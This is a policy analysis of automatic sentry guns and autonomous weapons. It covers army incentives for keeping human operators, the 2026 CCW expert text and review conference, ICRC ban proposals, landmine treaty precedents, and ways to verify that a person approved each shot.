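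At the air base, self-interest is enough, even for an army that doesn't care about civilians at all. At the farmland fence, the guards are behind the gun and the farmers are in front of it, so the army's own losses give it no reason to keep the operator. It will do so only if it gives a civilian's life more than a tenth of the weight of a soldier's. Against drones, automatic fire would save more lives overall, and an army that valued everyone equally would choose it. (The formula describes incentives and not the law, which doesn't let an army trade civilians' lives for its soldiers' in this way.)

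Armies don't always respond to their own losses as the formula predicts. Patriot's errors killed friendly airmen, yet Hawley found that training had barely increased 14 years later. The people who would have paid for longer training did not fly the aircraft. Armies can also keep safeguards for reasons largely unrelated to their losses, such as professional ethics, military discipline or fear of bad publicity, all of which raise *w*.

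A military faces much less internal pressure to keep a safeguard when the victims are civilians on the other side. The looser checks on Lavender's targets and the selective warnings near the Gaza fence, if the accounts of them are right, fit this pattern, because mistakes would mainly harm Palestinians. The Israeli army disputes much of this criticism, and it had other reasons to hurry after the attack of October 2023. But the incentives described here would not have stopped it from weakening these safeguards.

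Civilians in a country that hosts American bases are in a better position than a farmer beside a hostile border, because their government can ask the Americans to leave. As Gallego pointed out, that threat gives the Pentagon a reason to avoid killing them, even if its officials think only about military advantage. The farmer's government usually has no such leverage over the army across the border. If that army doesn't already value the farmer's life enough to keep a human operator, somebody outside it has to give it a reason to, through courts, sanctions or conditions on the sale of the gun.

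## What binding rules would require

International humanitarian law (IHL) already gives civilians, such as a farmer beside a border fence, some protection in an armed conflict. Governments disagree about whether that protection is enough when a gun fires by itself. In September 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, but in November they could not agree to make the rules binding.

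### Weapons reviews and responsibility under existing law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, before adopting any new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a sentry gun, reviewers would first ask whether any treaty bans it and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They would then ask whether soldiers can direct its fire at combatants, which depends on its false-alarm rate and where the army plans to put it. They might approve the Super aEgis II for use with operator authorisation but forbid automatic fire wherever civilians can enter.

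Mexico told CCW experts in September that states need legal reviews to identify in advance the conditions for using a weapon lawfully, according to a United Nations transcript. But each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind them as treaty law, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

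If an automated gun unlawfully shoots somebody, the state that used it is responsible, whether or not a person approved the shot, but it is harder to hold an individual responsible. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent, and courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a gun cannot commit a crime, so if it shoots a farmer by itself, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

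If an officer switches on automatic fire in the honest belief that the software ignores farmers, the state has probably broken its duty to take precautions, but the officer may have committed no crime. Panama argued in September that human control is necessary partly so that somebody is legally responsible when a weapon's use violates the law, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the experts' meetings. Opponents of new rules correctly reply that the law has always addressed people and that a person always decides to use the weapon, but this doesn't help much if that person lacked the knowledge needed for a conviction.

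Human operators' mistakes often go unpunished too. Nobody faced charges or discipline over the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to name the person who sets the gun's limits and to make sure that person knows its error rates. An officer who skipped this step could then be disciplined, even if nobody could prove intent to kill a civilian.

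### How the experts define an autonomous weapon

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on its text for three years, including 30 days of formal meetings. It had to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it did not have to decide whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the adoption to Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts it in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right because, on the afternoon of the 4th, In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

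The experts' draft from the previous winter, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier version mentioned only selecting and engaging. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to add "identify" as among the most debated questions at one session in 2025. The addition narrows the definition, because a weapon may fall outside it if a person has to identify each target, even though software does the rest.

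Some governments wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed for or on its main function, but the group did not accept this. A United Nations transcript of 4 September records In den Bosch explaining that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so it depends on what the weapon can do. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even if its owner has never switched the mode on.

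The definition treats attacks on a "specific group of targets" differently, using a phrase that closely resembles one in the Pentagon's directive. In den Bosch said the phrase means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a whole category from which the weapon chooses. An operator who marks four armed men on the screen has picked a specific group, while one who tells the gun to fire at anyone who crosses a line has only defined a category. The explanation doesn't settle how long a formation remains the same group after it scatters, which was Just Security's question about the drone swarm.

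The definition is also unclear about guns that only software prevents from firing automatically. SIPRI describes no automatic mode for the Sentry Tech, and the Bullfrog's maker says software protections block fully autonomous attacks. New software might let either gun fire automatically without any change to the hardware. If "capable" included everything a programmer could make a gun do, the definition would cover many remote-controlled guns that detect people automatically. If it included only what the installed software can do, a maker could sell the gun without an automatic mode and add one later in an update. A treaty would have to address this, perhaps by counting a gun as capable unless a physical part prevents automatic fire.

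### From the December draft to the September text

The adopted text kept the basic structure of the December draft, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The table compares the two texts. Its account of the September text is based on statements by the chair, Human Rights Watch and delegations.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator | Also based on capability |
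| Prohibited weapons | Those that soldiers cannot use in compliance with IHL | Also restricted |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Targets | Restrict use to "military objects" | Removed before the September session |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
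| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Apparently "must", though Türkiye takes this to mean only existing duties |

Many delegations cared most about paragraph 36, on the role of people. The December version listed ways for states to ensure human judgement and control. A responsible chain of command would operate the weapon, and a human would assess the legal obligations. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The weapon would not be able to significantly change its own mission. People would be able to deactivate it in time, or it would have a mechanism to disable itself. The ICRC says armies already use most of these limits.

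Neither version required a person to approve each shot. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise judgement before the weapon selects a target. By September 2026 several governments were saying that it could mean that. Canada told the group that control might be direct or indirect and might come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

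Israel preferred the word order "control and human judgment", because some people might read "human judgment and control" as requiring someone to control the weapon throughout its operation. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the group to attach "human" to both words, because a government could otherwise claim that a software limit was a form of control. Greece accepted the new order because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

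The ICRC said in the same debate that IHL requires users to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. This answers much of Israel's concern, but the ICRC also insisted that every listed measure was necessary, while Canada thought states could choose among them according to the circumstances. If the measures are optional, an army could limit the area in which a sentry gun operates and let it run all month, but if all of them are required, the army would also have to limit the duration, although the draft sets no maximum.

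On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the clause on manufacture, which would have applied to the governments of countries that make and sell guns as well as to the armies that fire them. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, whereas "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript from the session. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

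The final version also dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, requirements that were not in the December draft but had appeared by July 2026. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not consider such terms to be agreed concepts in IHL. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

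The chair's summary of the adopted text still includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This is weaker than requiring reliability, because an officer may fully understand that a gun fires at any upright, warm shape without that making the gun less likely to shoot a farmer.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the text narrowed the applicable law from all international law to IHL. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records In den Bosch describing it as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Either way, the text offers little to someone who climbs a border fence in peacetime. A broader reference would not have solved that problem, because the CCW covers only armed conflict. It might have helped people under occupation, where soldiers also do police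 work.

### One gun, with and without operator approval

The Super aEgis II can be set to require a password and a manual command before firing, or to fire without either. The September text would cover the gun in both modes because its definition depends on what a weapon can do. The table shows how the text's main requirements, and a stricter ICRC proposal, would probably apply if the gun were guarding a fence during an armed conflict.

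| Requirement | Operator approves each shot | Gun fires at people automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | Probably met if the operator can tell who the person is | Possibly met in a sealed zone; very hard to meet beside farmland |
| Control and human judgment | Met if the approval is more than a formality | Some governments would accept limits set in advance |
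| Legal review | Covers the whole gun, including its unused automatic mode | The same |
| ICRC ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Probably broken while the gun keeps its automatic mode | Broken |

A commander can anticipate that the automatic gun, if used beside farmland, will fire at nearly everyone who enters, because its software cannot tell a farmer from a soldier. The commander cannot limit its effects to combatants, so using it there would probably be an indiscriminate attack, which existing law already forbids. The text would make that prohibition more explicit, and an officer who had to record the expected effects before switching the gun on would find it harder to claim not to have foreseen them.

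The text might allow automatic fire in a zone that really is closed to civilians. The commander would set the area and hours, keep a way to switch the gun off and accept responsibility for the result. The gun might still kill a soldier who was trying to surrender, which would violate IHL. But governments would probably disagree about whether this risk alone made the automatic mode unlawful, because the text does not directly address weapons that target people.

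Under the September text, an army that bought the gun set to require operator approval could also switch it to automatic fire during a crisis, if its lawyers thought the new use complied with IHL. If the text became a treaty unchanged, operator approval would therefore remain largely a voluntary safeguard.

### The Red Cross proposals to protect people from automatic fire

A clause in the December draft might have prevented this by asking states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which do not include soldiers on foot. The clause was only a recommendation, but opponents of automatic sentry guns could have cited it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the September session, proposed restoring the restriction and adding an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

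The proposed ban covers developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban also covers weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, apparently to close loopholes. Without those words, a maker might claim that its gun targets rifles rather than the people carrying them.

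The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL. It also mentions the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that leaves a gun running when it knows the gun cannot recognise surrender comes close to fighting on that basis. The ICRC warns that police forces, criminals and terrorists could also acquire these weapons.

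The ban would prohibit more than automatic fire by the Super aEgis II. It covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by the people they target, and DoDAAM designed the gun to fire at people without an operator. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, an army would probably break the rule even if it used the gun only with operator approval. DoDAAM could solve this by removing the automatic mode, ideally with a physical lock like the one in the American patent. The Sentry Tech could probably stay in service unchanged, since its operator decides whether to fire.

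The ban would allow a gun that shoots only at drones, but the gun would also have to satisfy the ICRC's second proposal, which would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature". An attack drone built for an army clearly qualifies, but a hobby drone that soldiers use for reconnaissance may not, because only its use makes it military. The operator of a Bullfrog might therefore have to approve firing at the hobby drone.

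Under the ban, an army facing a mass raid could not switch its guns to automatic fire, as Velez-Green wants South Korea to be able to do. It would need more operators or more soldiers near the fence. But it would know that in advance, and it could still use automatic fire against missiles and attack drones, where operators have only seconds to decide. A ban on targeting people therefore seems much easier to justify than a ban on all automatic weapons.

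The ICRC's proposed ban would also be clearer than a requirement for human control. Governments could disagree about whether an officer who set a gun's limits still had control a month later. Under the ban, they would only have to establish whether the gun could fire at a person without somebody choosing that person. The September text includes neither of the ICRC's proposals, as far as the accounts of it show, though the ICRC had said before the session that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations without them.

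### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations had been growing quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 were about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, far short of the consensus it requires.

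The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

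Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names all three countries and reports that they mainly objected to making the future instrument binding. Russia may have obstructed the meetings most, but dropping its veto would not have been enough if the other two had kept theirs.

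On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Experts will draft it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called this a significant achievement. Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

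Campaigners were much less impressed. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The mandate is still an improvement on the previous one, which only required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself, and drafting it may in practice be much like negotiating it.

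The more serious problem is that a recommendation to make it binding will again need consensus. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, predicted that the experts might fail to agree on the outstanding issues and that, even if they did agree, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The experts did better than Liu expected, but Liu was right about the timing of negotiations. Unless Russia, the United States and Israel change their positions by 2028, the most likely result within the CCW is a non-binding document or another extension.

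### Why some governments oppose new rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that people must control such weapons but thinks each state should decide how. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war.

The last claim may be true of some weapons. Software that recognises a tank may put fewer civilians at risk than artillery fired at the whole field around it. But the ICRC's proposals would allow autonomous attacks on tanks, so this benefit is a poor reason to reject the proposals. Austria opposed national discretion, warning that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. If each state decides what human control means, a government could decide that one judgement a month is sufficient and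 not be in breach.

Russia's argument that existing law is enough is stronger against some hopes for a treaty than others. If Russian operators did send the Molniya drone to attack a civilian petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrainian investigators believe, IHL already forbade the attack, and another rule would not have stopped people who were willing to break that one. A treaty is more likely to help where an army wants to obey the law but can choose a convenient interpretation of it, or where a manufacturer would remove an automatic mode if its government banned it.

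The United States was fairly positive about the text in September. Its delegate said that the draft dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation, and that the main remaining work was to state the law accurately, since governments belong to different treaties. This concern is reasonable, because a text that presented a duty under Additional Protocol I as universal would create a new obligation for states that never joined the Protocol. But it is a reason to draft carefully, and doesn't explain why the final instrument shouldn't be binding. Alabama Public Radio's report suggests another motive, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons.

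Türkiye stated its reservations most fully. The maker of the Kargu-2 drone is Turkish, so the government has an industry to protect as well as legal concerns. Hours before the experts adopted their text, its delegate put these points on record:

- The word "must" reflects only obligations that a state already has, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
- References to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase.
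- A weapon may still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.
- The text does not restrict legitimate research or industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data.
- The group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

The objection to constant control has largely succeeded, since even the ICRC asks for control over a weapon's effects rather than constant control. Singapore made a related point about air defence, where incoming threats may leave a person no time to intervene meaningfully. That is a good argument against requiring that a human be able to intervene throughout every weapon's operation, but it has little bearing on a gun facing people who walk at 5 km/h.

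Türkiye's reading of "must" would be more damaging if other governments adopted it. Each state would be bound only by its existing obligations, and the text would add almost nothing for countries outside the Protocol. Türkiye's statement does not change the agreed words, but Türkiye can cite it as its recorded position when the experts begin drafting in 2027. Austria told the preparatory meeting that these differences would be resolved only by work towards a concrete outcome, not by another round of discussion.

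### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997, and the UN General Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The resolution urged the CCW to finish its set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states in the same committee backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

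These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a government to join a treaty. Some of the 163 may want only a CCW protocol, or one so weak that it would not affect their own weapons. Still, if half of them joined a separate treaty, it would have more than 80 parties.

Russia says that discussing automated weapons in forums other than the CCW would be counterproductive. Britain considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work, and China wants a mandate that everyone can accept. They have a point, because the CCW includes the main military powers, and rules that those powers helped to write may influence them more than rules they boycotted. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. A government that doesn't want to be bound can stay out of a rule made in any forum, but only the CCW also lets it stop other states from adopting the rule.

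The effect of binding rules on sentry guns would depend heavily on South Korea. It makes two of the three models in SIPRI's survey that target people, and in September its delegate was ready to accept the chair's draft unchanged. That draft contained no ban on targeting people, so South Korea might refuse a stricter treaty. If it did join one, DoDAAM would have to change the Super aEgis II for every customer, including those in countries that had not joined. Israel would probably not join.

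A separate treaty could also apply the ban in peacetime, including to police and border guards, whom a CCW protocol would cover only during an armed conflict. That would matter on most of the world's borders, where there is no war and the people who approach a fence are migrants, smugglers or farmers.

Supporters of binding rules could work on the CCW text until 2028 while preparing a treaty of their own. Some reluctant governments might become more flexible if they risked being left out. If the CCW then produced only a non-binding document, a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably do more good, even without Russia and the United States, because it would bind at least some makers and buyers.

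### Putting human judgment into American law

A country can pass a national law without consensus in Geneva. The American defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, into statute. The Arms Control Association has reported that a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons. The provision does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. To become law, it must pass both chambers in the same form and be signed by the president.

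A statute would stop the Pentagon from unilaterally abandoning the standard of appropriate human judgment. It could also change what "any lawful use" means in contracts with AI companies. A use without such judgment would be unlawful, so a supplier could object to it without claiming a veto over military policy.

If Congress copied the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute, it would be just as vague there, and the Pentagon would still decide what was appropriate. To protect people from automatic sentry guns, Congress would have to add a more specific rule, such as requiring an operator to approve every shot at a person. It could also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement that the Pentagon couldn't waive.

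The effect of binding rules would also depend on how they define an autonomous weapon. S. 4697, a separate U.S. Senate bill, defines it as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the CCW draft uses "and" instead of "or". Read literally, the Senate definition would include a gun that only identifies people and leaves the shooting to an operator, so the Sentry Tech would count as autonomous. That could be useful in a law on testing, because an operator's decision depends heavily on what the software has identified. But a law that used this definition to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people would also outlaw guns that cannot fire without a person's approval.

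## Checking and enforcing a binding rule: what landmine law shows

Whatever definition a law uses, somebody has to check whether armies obey it. Landmines are the closest precedent, because a mine explodes when its victim comes near, much as an automatic sentry gun fires when a person enters its area. In 1996 the parties to the CCW made several safeguards for mines compulsory. In 1997 many governments agreed on a separate treaty banning mines that people set off by approaching or touching them.

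### Safeguards with numbers attached

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, took effect in December 1998. The United Nations treaty register lists 106 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea.

The Protocol requires an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand to fence the minefield, mark it visibly, keep soldiers watching it and clear the mines before leaving. The army can skip these steps only if the mines destroy or disable themselves on a fixed schedule. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always destroy or disable themselves on that schedule.

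No more than 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army laid 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days but only 10 could still work after 120 days, so the backup may fail in only about 1% of those left after 30 days.

Testers can check limits like these. Checking the one-in-1,000 limit directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same would be true of a one-in-1,000 limit on a weapon's target recognition. If the mine's two mechanisms fail independently, about 30 trials of the self-destruct device and 300 of the backup might be enough. Other standards are just as specific. A mine must give a detector a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron, and a triangular warning sign must measure at least 28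 by 20 cm.

The Protocol doesn't cover sentry guns, because a gun isn't a munition that explodes when somebody approaches. But a similar rule could confine automatic guns to fenced and monitored ground, require them to switch off after a set number of hours and limit how often the timer may fail. These limits would be much easier for inspectors to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment", though they wouldn't make the gun any better at distinguishing a farmer from a soldier.

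The Protocol also includes concessions to armies in danger. Soldiers may use mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees without a fence for up to 72 hours, if they stay close by and keep civilians out. An army that loses a minefield to an enemy attack doesn't have to maintain the fence. Governments could also delay meeting the self-destruction standards for older mines by up to nine years.

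The Protocol leaves enforcement mostly to the parties. They report each year and hold conferences, but there are no inspectors. Each party must train its soldiers in the rules and punish anyone who breaks them by wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians in an armed conflict.

### Who sets off the explosion

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to finish clearance.

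The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A munition that a soldier sets off by wire or radio therefore remains lawful. For example, a soldier can use a hand-held switch to fire the Claymore, an American mine that throws steel balls in one direction. The convention bans the same mine only when it is set up with a tripwire, so that the next person to walk past sets it off.

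This distinction closely resembles the one between the Super aEgis II's automatic mode and its password mode. It is clear because it concerns only who triggers the weapon, but that also means it doesn't ensure good judgement. A soldier who fires a Claymore at a noise in the dark complies with the Ottawa Convention, and an operator who approved every alert would comply with a similar ban on automatic guns.

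### Did the ban work?

The ban has nearly eliminated stockpiles among the countries that joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, counts 162 parties and reports that 157 of them say they have no stockpiled anti-personnel mines. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they were due to destroy by 2008 and 2010 respectively, according to *Landmine Monitor* (2025).

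About 35 countries are not parties to the Ottawa Convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India and South Korea. They don't have to report their stockpiles under it, so outsiders know much less about what they hold. Four of these countries, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, used anti-personnel mines in the latest reporting period. So did armed groups in several countries and Ukraine, which is a party and therefore breached its obligations.

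Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 5,078 were civilians. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The total is a poor measure of whether countries obey the ban, because it includes casualties from unexploded bombs and mines from old wars. It rose by 650 from 2024, and the count for Syria alone rose by 587, as people returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a better indicator. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

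The ban seems to have changed its members' stockpiles much more than the behaviour of non-members. Some of that success may reflect who joined, since governments that expected to need mines had a reason to stay out. Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested how members would behave once they thought they needed mines again.

### The European withdrawals

Five countries near Russia were the first ever to leave the Ottawa Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. The five governments argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their security, according to a speaker in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025).

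The withdrawals were lawful because none of the five was at war. A country that is fighting when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the Ottawa Convention rather than withdraw, but Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful. Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including some that were 3D-printed and some dropped from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

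Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, more than a quarter of the number that parties have destroyed. Finland intends to start making a million in 2028. All five countries still belong to Amended Protocol II, so they must fence their mines or make them self-destruct.

A government that feared a mass raid might similarly leave a treaty on sentry guns. But the Ottawa Convention slowed the five countries down, because they had to decide publicly, wait six months, and then find new mines to replace those they had destroyed. The United States had limited itself only by policy, and in 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmine use, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports.

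If a treaty only required an army to disable its guns' automatic mode in software, the army could reinstall the mode on the day its withdrawal took effect. Requiring a physical lock in the firing circuit would make rearming much slower, because the army would at least have to rebuild each gun.

### Why a gun is harder to check than a mine

Deminers can often identify a mine from its remains, and a tripwire on a Claymore is visible, but a bullet from a sentry gun looks the same whether or not an operator approved the shot.

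Inspecting the gun beforehand doesn't solve the problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that making a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Armies would probably find code inspections far too intrusive, and Türkiye has already objected to sharing source code. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong, an army could soon upload a different version, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

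Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. The inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that AI has no comparable test, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network don't yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

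A sentry gun may be easier to check than AI in general, because inspectors only need to know whether it can fire without a person. They could examine a physical arming circuit like the one in the American patent without reading any code, then seal it. A broken seal at the next visit would suggest tampering. But if an operator could leave the arming switch closed all night, altered software might still fire the gun by itself, so the switch would have to reset after every engagement.

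### Gubrud and Altmann's engagement records

Instead of trying to prove that a weapon could never fire by itself, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. For a sentry gun, their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing a personal code. The gun won't work without the keys.
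2. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select the target and fire.
3. Software calculates a hash of this record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
4. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash and the time of the command.
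5. The console sends both to another glass box on the gun, which separately logs when the gun fires.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes and check the boxes. The army keeps the videos.
7. If the organisation later asks about a shot, the army hands over the record. The inspectors recalculate the hash and compare it with the one they already hold.

Suppose the gun's box logs a shot at 02:14:07. The army would have to produce a record whose hash matched one the console had stored a little earlier, say at 02:14:05. If the console had no hash for that shot, or had stored it only after the gun fired, the gun may have fired by itself. The army couldn't edit the video afterwards without breaking the match, because with a common 256-bit hash the chance that an altered record would match by accident is one in 2²⁵⁶, effectively zero.

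Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer affect the fighting. Inspectors could check shots at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could. If a gun had fired 1,000 times, 20 of them automatically, a random sample of 50 records would include at least one automatic shot about 64% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 96% of the time.

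The scheme can show that somebody gave an order but not that they thought about it. An officer who approved each target in 20 seconds, as one described doing with Lavender, would pass its check. Still, the record would show how long the operator took and what was on the screen. An army that studied its records could then measure how often its operators approve false alerts.

An army could try to cheat by using an unregistered gun, disconnecting a box or claiming that shelling had destroyed the records. It could also stage the video, but it would need the fake ready almost immediately, before the console stored the hash. Producing a fake that quickly was harder in 2013 than it is now that AI can generate video. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

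A drone that destroys itself must send its record to the control station before it hits the target, and jamming may block the transmission. Sending the record is much easier for a sentry gun with a wired link. The equipment should also be cheap, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

### Newer proposals

Some researchers want to make it possible to verify what software a computer is running. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a separate tamper-resistant processor that would let others verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. They suggest that states could use such chips to prove that their drones require a human in the loop.

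This would be closer to checking a gun before it fires, but the proposal mainly concerns the most powerful AI chips. A gun that only has to recognise a person needs much less computing power, and its maker could bypass the special chip by adding an ordinary computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

Inspecting a sample of chips would work poorly for a small number of guns. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors who thoroughly tested one chip in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If an army had compromised only the 20 chips in its border guns, the chance would be about 2%. Inspectors would instead have to examine nearly every gun, which is feasible when there are only 20.

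*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a defence ministry register each autonomous system with the exact state of its software, and tie the weapons review to that version. This would address the problem of monthly retraining, because a retrained version would no longer match the one that lawyers had reviewed. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if a separate legal check for each designated officer allowed it. But the proposal applies the commander's judgement "at the speed of the system", which sounds more like rules written in advance than a person looking at each target. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one.

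A country could also prove its compliance without waiting for a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes a state that follows a detailed protocol, publishes open data and perhaps invites independent observers. The paper applies the idea to nuclear weapons and space, but South Korea could similarly let observers watch engineers remove the automatic mode from its sentry guns.

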